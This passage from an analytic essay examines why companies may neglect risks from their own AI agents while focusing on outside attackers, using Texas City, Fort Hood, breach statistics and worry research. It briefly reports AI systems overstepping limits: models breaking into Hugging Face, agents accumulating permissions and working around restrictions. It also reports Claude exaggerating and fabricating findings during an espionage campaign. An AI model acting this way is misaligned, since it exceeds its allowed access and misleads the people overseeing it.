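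This is plausible, but research on the two labels supports only part of it. In *Discerning threats and opportunities*, Jackson and Dutton (1988) report two studies of how managers classify issues. They found signs of a "threat bias", meaning that managers were more sensitive to features that suggest a threat than to features that suggest an opportunity. A board with this bias should notice the danger if it is told that a new agent can open every customer's file. The opportunity label can therefore hide the danger only if the proposal omits this fact, either because its writers didn't know it or because they preferred not to mention it.

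A later test, *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, found that threats affected companies' actions as earlier work predicted, but opportunities did not. So there is better evidence that calling something a threat prompts an organization to act than that calling something an opportunity makes it complacent. The threat effect alone may be enough to skew effort towards outside attacks, if those attacks set off a special response while AI adoption gets ordinary project management.

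### People who watch insiders and people who build AI

Companies already have personnel-security staff who vet employees, control their access and look for signs that someone has become a danger. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and observe that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". Like an employee, an AI agent has legitimate access to valuable things and can misuse it. Yet Martin and Mercer think that few people in personnel security give AI insiders much thought, and that few AI experts know or ask much about insider risk.

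They believe the second group could use some of what the first group knows. For example, most known human insiders became harmful after they joined, and few joined with hostile plans. If agents are similar, a check at purchase will miss much of the danger, because a later update or a manipulated document could change how an agent behaves. Insiders also tend to acquire more access than their role gave them, as agents often do.

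Martin and Mercer base their view of two professions on informed judgement rather than a survey. They wrote in April 2025, when agents were the latest development, and the six agencies' guidance of 2026 shows that at least some government specialists now think carefully about agents' privileges. Martin and Mercer say few cases are known because no one is actively searching. That may be true, but cases would also be few if AI insiders rarely did harm. Several of their examples come from experiments, and they point out that these can be explained without any intention to deceive.

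The split between personnel security and AI has a structural cause. Personnel security often belongs to human resources or physical security, and AI to engineering, so a person can do either job very well for years without meeting anyone who does the other.

### Guards, files and a definition

Nuclear facilities give some idea of what happens when an organization organizes its security around outside threats. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws lessons for nuclear security managers from failures at armies, banks, intelligence agencies and nuclear sites. Insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Yet the guide lists "excessive focus on external threats" among the practices that recur in past failures.

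Their most dramatic case is the assassination of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister. In June 1984 she ordered an operation against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, and death threats followed. Her security service brought in more guards. The officer in charge later said that the reorganization was meant to prevent an attack from outside, and that nobody had foreseen an attempt inside the house. On October 31 two of her own bodyguards killed her. But officials had foreseen at least some of the risk, and had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused because she could hardly claim to be secular while removing members of one community from her home. Since she had a respectable reason for refusing, the case is a poor example of an organization missing a threat purely because of its structure.

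The shooting at Fort Hood in Texas is a better example. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people there. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors. The army kept a detailed file on him at his local post, but it destroyed such files when an officer moved on. The evaluations that traveled with him contained only yes-or-no answers and an overall rating, and all of them were positive. An FBI-led task force in San Diego had found his emails to a foreign terrorist, but the Washington office had jurisdiction, and each office believed the other was monitoring him. When the Washington office looked into him, it read the positive evaluations and concluded that the emails were for research.

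A company could easily reproduce this arrangement with an AI agent. The team that runs the agent might keep logs that record it twice trying to open files it didn't need. The summary for the board would show a green light beside "AI assistant", and someone would delete the logs when the team disbanded.

Of Bunn and Sagan's points, the one about definitions may apply best to AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency defined an insider as a kind of adversary, and an adversary as someone who carries out or attempts a malicious act. An organization that uses this definition will screen for disloyalty and overlook people who do damage through carelessness or bad judgement. Bunn and Sagan quote an American security expert who thinks careless and complacent insiders are the greater threat. Most of an AI agent's failures also need no malice, so a department that looks for enemies could overlook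 them even with "insider risk" on its list.

The cases have limits as evidence. Bunn and Sagan chose failures and didn't compare them with organizations that had the same habits and came to no harm. Insiders took part in every known theft, perhaps partly because good fences stop thieves who have no inside help. If so, the fences didn't necessarily cost too much, but another dollar might do more good if spent on security inside them.

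### Texas City

The best-documented precedent is an industrial accident at BP's refinery in Texas City. On March 23, 2005, workers there were restarting a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, the vapor ignited, and the explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. In 2007, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board published findings that traced the disaster to failings at every level of the company.

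BP's safety efforts had concentrated on personal safety, which concerns falls, vehicle accidents and other injuries to individuals, rather than process safety, which means keeping dangerous chemicals contained. The company judged its performance chiefly by the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers, a rate that leaves out deaths. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining business that their injury rate was the "best ever". Between 2002 and 2004, the number of times substances escaped from the equipment rose from 399 a year to 607.

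Several features of the organization kept these figures apart. Amoco, which owned the refinery until BP took over in 1999, had a central process-safety group that reported to a senior vice president. BP dispersed the group's work among its businesses, which saved money. Each refinery's head was supposed to send BP's group chief executive an annual report on safety. In practice the reports went to a vice president's staff, who merged them, and managers then condensed the result further. The version for 2004 that went to the chief executive mentioned "real advancements" but omitted the three major incidents and three deaths at Texas City that year.

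The refinery's bonus formula also favored cost over safety, with cost targets determining 50% of the bonus and safety 10%. For 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure in the formula was the injury rate. The share of process-safety tasks completed on time dropped out of the formula in 2003, and that share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process-safety manager linked the decline to the change in the formula.

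The Safety Board's evidence suggests that BP's leaders did not receive some information about risk and failed to act on some that they did receive. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Safety Board, left both possibilities open, saying that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" the information, according to Claims Journal (2007). The annual reports left things out. But in 2002 executives in London saw a study that warned of a major incident, and in February 2005 two vice presidents heard about the plant's condition, the budget cuts and the pressure to keep producing. Senior executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because the injury rate was improving. Izundu reported that an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, likewise concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for acceptable process safety.

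For a company with AI agents, the equivalent of the injury rate might be the share of staff who click on a test phishing email. It's sensible to measure, it changes every month and managers can improve it, but it could reach its best level ever while the agents accumulate permissions. The comparison is imperfect because both of BP's safety problems were inside the company. Texas City shows that a measured risk can hide an unmeasured one, so a company that counted its agents' mistakes carefully but had no figures on attackers could instead overlook the attackers.

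Texas City also counts against the idea that vividness governs attention. Few industrial hazards are easier to picture than an exploding refinery, and consultants who surveyed the site in late 2004 had never met such "intensity of worry" about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. In October 2004, senior executives saw a presentation with photographs of workers who had died. Two of that year's three major accidents concerned process safety, yet the plan that followed was about getting workers to obey the rules. The deaths got the executives' attention, but the company's existing ideas about safety determined what they did next.

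### Who gains and who pays

Incentives can produce neglect even when everyone has the facts. Suppose the insurer's agent will save $200,000 a month, and working out narrower permissions would delay its launch by a month. The narrower permissions would avert $300,000 of expected loss over the agent's life, of which $120,000 would fall on the insurer and $180,000 on customers who would never claim it back. The delay would bring a net benefit of $100,000 when everyone's losses are counted, but it would cost the insurer $80,000, because the insurer would give up $200,000 in savings to avoid $120,000 in losses.

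If a rival with faster service would take $150,000 of the insurer's profit during that month, the insurer's cost of waiting rises to $230,000. But the rival gains that $150,000, so the two companies together lose none of it. Neither would lose it if both waited, but each has reason to hurry in case the other does.

The manager in charge may have even less reason to wait. If the bonus depends on the launch date and the manager expects to change jobs within a year, even the insurer's own $120,000 is mostly a concern for someone else. At Texas City, the consultants found that avoiding spending on the condition of the equipment was more acceptable because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch".

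These are different failures, although people tend to call both of them bad incentives. When the harm falls on customers, the insurer can divide its effort in the way that best serves its own interests and still cause too much harm overall. But the insurer misallocates effort even by the standard of its own interests if a manager's bonus conflicts with them. Making companies pay for harm to outsiders would help with the first problem but might not affect the second.

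*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the history of industrial disasters to AI and argues that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand but didn't act, for social, political and economic reasons. Its example of commercial pressure is Boeing, which cut back many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence. But the subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, pilots did not learn of important differences, and fatal crashes followed. A company that moves an agent from a small trial to its live customer database because the trial went well is reasoning in the same way.

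Blame also affects which risks people raise. The CISO can describe a wave of deepfake fraud and ask for money without accusing a colleague, because no one at the insurer is responsible for the criminals. Anyone who reports that the agent has too much access is implicitly criticizing the head of customer service, who asked for it, and whoever in IT agreed. The difference is smaller after an attack succeeds, since the CISO then has to answer for it too. But companies set most of their budgets before anything has gone wrong, when talking about outsiders is much less awkward.

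Several of Bunn and Sagan's cases show people avoiding this kind of awkwardness. At Fort Hood, the process for removing an officer was laborious, and Hasan's colleagues at his previous post knew that he would soon be leaving. In the army, someone who gets a good review so that another command will take them is said to be "packaged for export". At Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site, the security contractor's pay depended partly on the results of mock attacks. Its managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target, and several participants said that the defenders had disabled the sensors that recorded hits on them. The contractor earned ratings of "outstanding" and $2.2 million in bonuses. If the team that deployed an agent also designs and grades its safety test, a good result may be weak evidence that the agent is safe.

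### Models that stay inside the laboratory

AI laboratories might have weaker incentives to make systems safe when they use them only internally. Stix and colleagues argue that a company that uses advanced AI to automate its researchers' work could gain a lead that rivals find increasingly hard to close. They expect this "winner takes all" competition to encourage companies to keep their best systems for themselves. Customers, journalists and competitors look for faults in released models but not in those used only internally, so a company has less commercial reason to make an internal model safe before using it.

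It doesn't follow that laboratories take less care. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that companies use internal systems with minimal scrutiny and incomplete guardrails, but they acknowledge that no public evidence settles the matter. Laboratories also have a strong incentive to be careful, because a misbehaving internal model can damage their own code, research and secrets first, and they bear those losses themselves. The argument is therefore stronger for harm that spreads to others, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, than for a model that spoils its developer's experiments undetected. Even in the second case, a laboratory that thinks it is losing a race may accept a risk to its own work that it would otherwise refuse.

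### Biased designers and expensive lawsuits

A defender of the psychological explanation might object that the people who designed these structures also overrate attackers, so their biases take effect through the structures. Perhaps the insurer has a department for outside threats and none for its own AI because its leaders fear criminals more. Bunn and Sagan blame "organizational and cognitive biases" together, and mention people's tendency to assume that an employee they like is trustworthy. Ocasio, too, thinks meetings and reports work partly by making some issues easier to call to mind, which is the availability heuristic.

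The explanations do overlap, as the objection says, but many structures have other origins. BP dispersed its process-safety staff because of a merger, and the change saved money. Security departments watch the perimeter largely because companies set them up before there were AI agents to watch. Structures can also outlast the opinions of the people in them. The consultants at Texas City had never seen so many changes of leadership and organization in so short a time, yet the emphasis on personal safety survived them all. If individual opinions had been the main cause, some of the newcomers should have brought a different emphasis. This evidence is only suggestive, because the newcomers came from the same company and inherited the same bonus formula, and the turnover itself made safety harder to manage.

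Another objection to the incentive argument is that the company eventually bears the losses itself, through lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. BP's losses from the explosion exceeded $1.5 billion, more than the "over $1 billion" in profit that its managers had celebrated for the refinery's best year. In February 2005 the refinery's managers had asked the company to restore $41 million of budget cuts. That money would have paid for itself in BP's own accounts if it had lowered the chance of such a disaster by about three percentage points, though nobody can know whether it would have. The sums suggest that BP had plenty at stake, so a shortage of liability is unlikely to be the main reason it failed to act.

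This reply to the incentive argument holds for large, traceable disasters. It is weaker when the manager will have moved on by the time the lawsuit arrives, and when small harms are spread over many people. If an agent wrongly rejects 4,000 claims worth $50 each, the customers lose $200,000 between them, but hardly any will think it worth hiring a lawyer, and most won't know that an agent was involved. Concern for reputation leaves the same gap, because reputational damage depends on somebody finding out.

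### Telling the explanations apart

When a company's agent has done harm, the company's records may help show why nobody prevented it. If a warning existed but never reached the leaders, the cause is probably structural. If it reached them and they thought the danger slight, they misjudged it, perhaps because other dangers were more vivid. If they thought the danger serious and still did nothing, the most likely reason is what they stood to lose by acting. Minutes and emails from the time are better evidence than interviews, because leaders have good reason to say afterwards that no one told them. Even in those records, a bad incentive can look like an honest mistake, because people can talk themselves into believing what suits them.

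Comparing companies before and after a change would be more convincing. The explanations make different predictions about what should move attention towards a company's own AI:

| Change | If vividness drives attention | If structure does | If incentives do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent at another company causes a dramatic, widely reported failure | Rises within days, then fades | Little change until someone gets a new task or report | Little change unless customers, insurers or courts react |
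| One executive becomes responsible for all agents and reports to the board every quarter | Little change | Rises and stays up | Rises only if that executive doesn't suffer for bad news |
| Managers' bonuses come to depend on the permissions their agents hold | Little change | Little change if nobody collects the figures | Rises, along with attempts to manipulate the figures |

A company that appoints an executive for AI agents has often just had a scare, so either the appointment or the scare could explain a rise in attention to the agents. To separate the two, researchers could study companies that reorganize for an unrelated reason, such as a merger, or to meet an outside deadline, as new disclosure and audit rules may require. They could then see whether the agents get more time on the agenda, and whether that lasts after news coverage fades.

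The fall in completed tasks at Texas City comes closest to such a test among the cases above. Performance on a measure dropped after it was removed from the bonus formula, with no obvious change in how frightening an explosion was. But this happened at one refinery that was also short of money and staff, and the evidence for the link is largely one manager's opinion. A stronger test would follow several companies that add agents' permissions to their bonus formulas in different years, with someone other than the managers counting the permissions.

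## The view that outside threats deserve most of the attention

The insurer's CISO might say that the company doesn't neglect its own AI, so bonus formulas and frightening headlines have nothing to explain. Criminals try to get into the company every day and their tools are improving, while the worst the customer-service agent has done so far is misfile a few complaints. In some surveys, leaders already rank their own AI as their main worry. On this view, spending most of the budget on outside threats matches where the losses occur, and much of that spending also protects against the company's own agents.

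### Losses on record

Victims of internet crime reported $20.9bn of losses to the FBI for 2025, 26% more than a year earlier, according to the bureau's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). About $3bn came from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier to redirect a payment. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, covers more than 22,000 of them between November 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders were behind 88% of the breaches and insiders were behind 12%, down from 18% the year before. The outsiders' share was 78% in education and 95% in manufacturing.

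AI accounts for little of the recorded losses. Losses in FBI complaints that mentioned AI came to $893m, about 4% of the total, and 71% of the $893m was from investment fraud, which mainly hits private individuals. AI-related business email compromise, the category closest to deepfake fraud against companies, cost $30m, or 1% of all losses from that crime, and the AI-related figure for ransomware was zero.

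Verizon also worked with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to study 793 people or groups that had misused Claude. Of the methods they sought AI help with for getting into a network, 44% were phishing. Yet phishing's share of actual breaches has barely changed in recent years, so Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organizations. But phishing breaches could be increasing even though their share is flat, if every kind of attack is becoming more common.

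The FBI's figures probably understate AI's role. Only 135 of its 24,768 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI, but a clerk who pays a false invoice can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the email. The ransomware total is also far too low, at less than $9,000 per complaint, because it normally leaves out lost business and repairs, and some victims report no loss at all. By comparison, IBM's study of 602 breached organizations found that a breach cost $6m on average, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*.

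The Consumer Federation of America tried to adjust for victims who never file a complaint. It estimated that Americans lost $148bn to all online scams and crimes, including $6.3bn to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's figures, so AI's share is still about 4%. The adjustment doesn't account for victims who filed a complaint but never noticed that the fraud involved AI.

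A bigger problem for the argument is that there is nothing to compare these losses with. The FBI collects complaints about crime, so an agent that wrongly cancels a firm's orders would not appear in its total. Verizon counts only breaches in which somebody saw data they shouldn't have, and its definition of an insider covers employees, contractors and interns but no AI systems. When an attacker works through a business partner, Verizon doesn't treat the partner as the culprit. If it handles agents the same way, a criminal who takes over a company's agent adds to the outsiders' 88%, even though the permissions the company gave the agent made the theft possible. Verizon also expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware and extortion campaigns for this edition, which alone may have raised the outsiders' share.

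The CISO could answer that if losses from organizations' own AI were as large as those from business email compromise, they would be hard to hide, even without an official count. That is reasonable for money that leaves a bank account, but less convincing for customer records that an agent copied to a place nobody has checked.

### An opponent who picks the target

An attack can do more damage than an accidental fault because an attacker can look for the place where a failure hurts most. Suppose the insurer has ten databases. Exposing either of the two that contain medical records would cost $10m, and exposing any of the other eight would cost $100,000. A fault that exposes one database at random costs $2.08m on average, but an attacker who can reach all ten and knows what they contain will choose one with medical records and cost the insurer $10m. If the insurer only counted incidents, it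 would treat the fault and the attack as equal.

Attackers also adapt to defenses. Verizon found that as defenders got better at detecting Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that criminals misuse, attackers relied on it less and increasingly used the same remote-access software as a company's staff. Ordinary software faults don't change in response to detection.

But an attacker's ability to adapt is a better reason to expect large losses than to spend more to prevent them. If the insurer locks down one of its two medical databases, the average cost of a random fault falls by $1m, but the attacker moves to the other database and the loss from the attack stays the same. The insurer has to lock down both to reduce the value of the attacker's best remaining target to $100,000. Half of a defense against an adaptive opponent can be worth much less than half as much as the whole defense, so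 a company that can't afford the rest might do better to spend the money on preventing faults.

Criminals also don't usually want the worst outcome for its own sake. In finance and insurance, money was a motive in 98% of breaches, and the things a thief can sell may not be the ones whose loss would hurt the victim most. Ransomware gangs come closer to seeking the worst outcome, because they cause damage in order to get paid.

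The best reply to the argument is that capable agents don't fail at random either. An agent pursuing a task can search for ways around whatever blocks it, including a security measure. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an AI system doing this kind of search for an attacker. People chose the targets, and Claude found and exploited vulnerabilities in them. The operators had set Claude to work as a penetration tester, a job that defenders also pay for and that involves much the same searching. So the ability to find a way in doesn't depend on a wish to do harm, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without an outsider picking the target.

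An agent that is only trying to finish its task has no particular reason to prefer the medical records, so attackers are still more dangerous in this respect. The difference mostly disappears when an outsider manipulates the company's own agent, because the agent then searches for what the outsider wants.

### A threat that is growing

Last year's losses are a poor guide to future losses if attackers are improving quickly. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in attacks on roughly 30 organizations, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful succeeded. It believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run largely without human intervention. But Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results.

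In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They were looking for flaws to fix, but fixing them was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the others were still within the usual 90 days for a fix, though some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. An attacker with a similar model could find such flaws and exploit them before they were patched.

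The most recent warning came in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer and use different mathematics. Still, both companies now plan to switch to the newer methods in the first half of 2027, though they had been planning to switch several years later, and they urge everyone else to hurry too.

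This evidence shows that attackers' capabilities have risen rapidly, but it shows much less about what attackers have done. Anthropic sells security tools, and it chooses which cases to publish. It said the cases in its September 2026 collection "aren't typical misuse", according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Verizon reports that Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the 793 misusers of Claude as high or critical risks. Verizon also found that AI was mostly helping them with techniques defenders already knew how to detect, but added that this assessment might soon be obsolete. Its breach data end in October 2025, before Mythos Preview, so they can't show how the 2026 models have affected losses.

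Risks from companies' own AI are growing as well, partly because a model that is better at breaking into a stranger's network is also better at getting around its owner's restrictions. Companies are also using more AI. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Unauthorized AI use had become the third most common non-malicious insider action in its data on information leaving companies, and its share had quadrupled. Rapid growth in outside threats justifies shifting attention toward them only if they are growing faster than inside risks, or if defenses against them take longer to build.

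Replacing cryptography takes a long time, which is a good reason to start early, but permissions are also slow to fix. Verizon found that it took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions in cloud systems run by companies' suppliers. An insurer that waits until its agent causes trouble to fix the agent's permissions may have started too late.

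### Controls that work against both

A CISO might object to the idea that outside threats and the company's own AI compete for budget. The FBI's advice on ransomware includes keeping offline backups and network logs and giving each account only the access it needs. In its May update, Anthropic recommended secure default settings, comprehensive logs and multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Several of these measures also limit what a company's own agent can do. Verizon singles out accounts that belong to software instead of people, because AI agents will probably use them.

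The case is strongest for permissions. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 83% of incidents in which attackers gained extra privileges did not involve exploiting a software vulnerability. Attackers often use excessive permissions and stolen passwords instead. So when the insurer narrows its agent's access to customer files, it also reduces what a criminal could reach by taking over the agent's account.

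Going through the usual controls one at a time shows where the overlap stops.

| Control | Against outside attackers | Against harm from the company's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Limit what a stolen account can reach | Limit what the agent can reach |
| Logs | Help staff notice and trace a break-in | Help if somebody checks what the agent does with its legitimate access |
| Offline backups | Restore files after ransomware | Restore files the agent deletes, but can't recall its emails or payments |
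| Patching | Closes known ways in | Removes some ways around restrictions, but doesn't stop misuse of access the agent already has |
| Multi-factor authentication | Stops many thieves who have a password | Does little once the agent has logged in |
| Phishing training and call-backs | Help staff resist deception | Do almost nothing |
| Post-quantum cryptography | Protects data from future codebreakers | Does almost nothing, since the agent can read the data anyway |
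| Human approval of irreversible actions | Helps mainly when the attacker works through the agent | Can stop a harmful action before it happens |
| Testing the agent after each update | Does little | Can reveal new and unwanted behavior |

Some controls don't even carry over from one outside threat to another. Verizon warns that training staff to recognize a phishing email is quite different from preparing a help desk for a persuasive caller.

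The overlap reduces the harm from a bad split. If $3m of a $5m budget goes on controls that protect equally well against both risks, leaders can misallocate only the other $2m. But a shared control helps with the company's AI only if somebody applies it there. A company can restrict its employees' accounts but exempt its agent so that the agent can work quickly. The survey in which only a third of security leaders applied least privilege to their agents suggests that many companies do this. Attention is also harder to share than software, because a board that spends an hour on deepfakes hasn't decided which actions its agent may take without approval.

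### What the next dollar has to avert

Defenders of this view have to show both that outside losses are larger and that the next dollar a company spends on outside threats prevents more loss than the next dollar it spends on managing the risks of its own AI. Larger losses alone are not enough, because most companies have been spending on outside threats for decades, and the losses that the FBI and Verizon record are what remains after that spending. Those losses could mean that companies should spend more or that their current spending does little good.

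The curve from the earlier example shows how much larger the outside losses would have to be. If a company has spent x million dollars on a risk and still expects to lose R, the next dollar averts R/(1+x). Suppose it spends $4.5m on outside threats and $0.5m on its own AI. The next dollar averts more loss when spent on outside threats only if the remaining outside loss is more than 5.5/1.5, or about 3.7, times the remaining loss from its own AI. Verizon's ratio of 88 to 12, or about 7.3, is well above that, but it compares numbers of breaches instead of losses, and the 12 represents human insiders rather than AI.

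Patching gives some direct evidence about what additional spending achieves. Verizon studied more than a billion records of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit. A week after detection, 60–70% of the vulnerabilities were still open, a share that had hardly changed despite three years of investment and pressure from regulators. Verizon sees "diminishing returns at current resource levels". The effort did help, since defenders patched 30% more of these vulnerabilities before they reached the official list of exploited flaws than in the previous year, but the number of vulnerabilities grew faster.

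More money could still help a great deal if it pays for whatever is in shortest supply. Anthropic thinks this is now people who can check and repair flaws, since finding them has become easy. Verizon thinks it matters most to choose the right flaws to patch, which may need better information more than a larger team. Neither compares the benefit with that of spending the same money on the company's own agents. A cyber insurer might be able to make that comparison if it knew which controls its customers had and what they later claimed for, though it would probably have many more claims for ransomware than for agents.

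## Does attention to one threat reduce attention to another?

The insurer's board could spend an extra hour on deepfakes without spending less time on the customer-service agent, if the directors were willing to hold a longer meeting. Those who say that outside threats draw attention away from a company's own AI usually assume crowding out, in which attention or resources for one risk fall because they rise for another.

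A company can also misallocate its effort without one threat drawing attention away from another. If nobody at the insurer would have checked the agent's permissions anyway, attention to deepfakes didn't cause that neglect, and dropping deepfakes from the board's agenda wouldn't make the agent any safer. A board has limited time to pay attention to threats and a security team has limited engineers to address them, but it's less clear that people have a limited capacity for worry.

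### A finite pool of worry

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so they worry less about one risk as they worry more about another. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer coined the term in 1991, according to the Association for Psychological Science. For example, farmers in the Argentine Pampas worried less about politics as they came to see the climate as a greater risk.

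The psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea to climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She argued that worry drives decisions about managing risks, and that people who aren't alarmed by a hazard take no precautions. If worry is limited, a scare about one danger could leave people less prepared for another. Weber therefore advised care in raising concern about global warming, because this might reduce concern about other risks.

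The COVID-19 pandemic provided a natural experiment because it gave people a large new worry within weeks. If people can only worry so much, their older worries should have shrunk. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, 2023) tracked worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less.

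The team's earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), draws on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. Attention to terrorism also fell as COVID-19 cases increased, although worry about it rose. People who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change, which the researchers summed up as "worry begets worry".

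But Twitter users and news media discussed the economy and unemployment more as they discussed COVID-19 more, presumably because the pandemic was putting people out of work. A board might likewise react to a deepfake fraud by asking what else AI could do to the company, and would then spend more time on the company's own agent. This probably depends on whether the directors see deepfakes and the agent as one subject. If the CISO presents deepfakes as a new kind of payment fraud, the directors may never discuss the agent.

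Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents were slightly more convinced in 2020 that climate change was real. Three months into lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the future of the world than COVID-19, and 33% thought the opposite.

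The share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months. Some fall was inevitable, because any topic's share shrinks when people add tweets about something else. But added tweets about the pandemic would have to make up more than half of all tweets to explain the whole fall, and only about 1.5% of tweets contained the word "covid". Even allowing for pandemic tweets that used other words, people seem to have tweeted less about climate change than before. Limited attention may not be the only reason, since lockdowns also stopped the marches that people used to tweet about.

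Attention also fell sharply on Facebook. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans' sharing of links about climate change fell by 80% in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts.

Research on the emotions in tweets seems to contradict the surveys, suggesting that worry about climate change did shrink. From 2019 to 2021, days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths tended to have fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extends this to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. Fear and anxiety in climate tweets declined during surges of the disease, even after the researchers allowed for media coverage, natural disasters and the 2020 presidential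 election. The relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

The results differ at least partly because surveys and tweets measure different things. Survey respondents all answer the same question, even if they haven't thought about climate change for months, while an analysis of tweets covers only people who chose to raise the subject that day. Suppose 100 people usually tweet about climate change, 50 of them anxiously and 50 calmly. During a surge in cases, 30 of the anxious ones tweet about the virus instead. The anxious share of climate tweets drops from 50% to 29%, although nobody's worry about the climate has changed. So the tweet results are at least as consistent with a limit on attention as with a limit on worry.

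A survey question about climate change brings it to mind, so a survey could miss a worry that had faded from daily life. Evensen and colleagues also asked whether climate change was real and serious, which is a judgement rather than a feeling. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites evidence that worry about the climate falls during armed conflicts. Still, the case for a limit on attention is considerably stronger than for a limit on worry.

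If the same is true of companies, a CISO may sincerely say in a survey that the company's own AI is the greatest danger it faces, then neglect the agent for a month while dealing with a wave of deepfake calls. Surveys of leaders' fears therefore can't show whether outside threats crowd out work on a company's own AI. But companies can protect attention to the agent in ways that Twitter users don't, such as by requiring regular reports on it.

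### Alarming stories about AI

Some critics similarly argue that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts the public from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

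One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

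The existential stories raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. If the stories distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen.

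One result did look like distraction. In the second experiment, people who read the existential stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. In the larger third experiment, ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The earlier drop was probably chance too, though the results don't rule out a small effect.

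These ratings are closer to worry than to attention. Participants can rate every harm highly, but a board that spends an hour on one item has an hour less for the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the finding counts against a simple distraction of individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas and funding. The comparison with companies is also loose, because stories about AI escaping human control resemble a company's worries about its own agents more than its worries about deepfake fraud.

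Even a real fall in attention to one threat may have a cause other than attention to another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT attracted investment in AI, and that the investment then made people more concerned about existential risk. It offers this as a simpler explanation than the one critics sometimes give, that talk of existential risk caused the hype and investment. Cause could be misread in a similar way inside a company. Better AI models make attackers more dangerous and agents more useful, so a board might discuss deepfakes more in the same year that it rushes to deploy its own agents. Someone who compared the minutes from two years could wrongly conclude that the attention to deepfakes had reduced the attention to the agents' risks.

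### What the FBI stopped investigating

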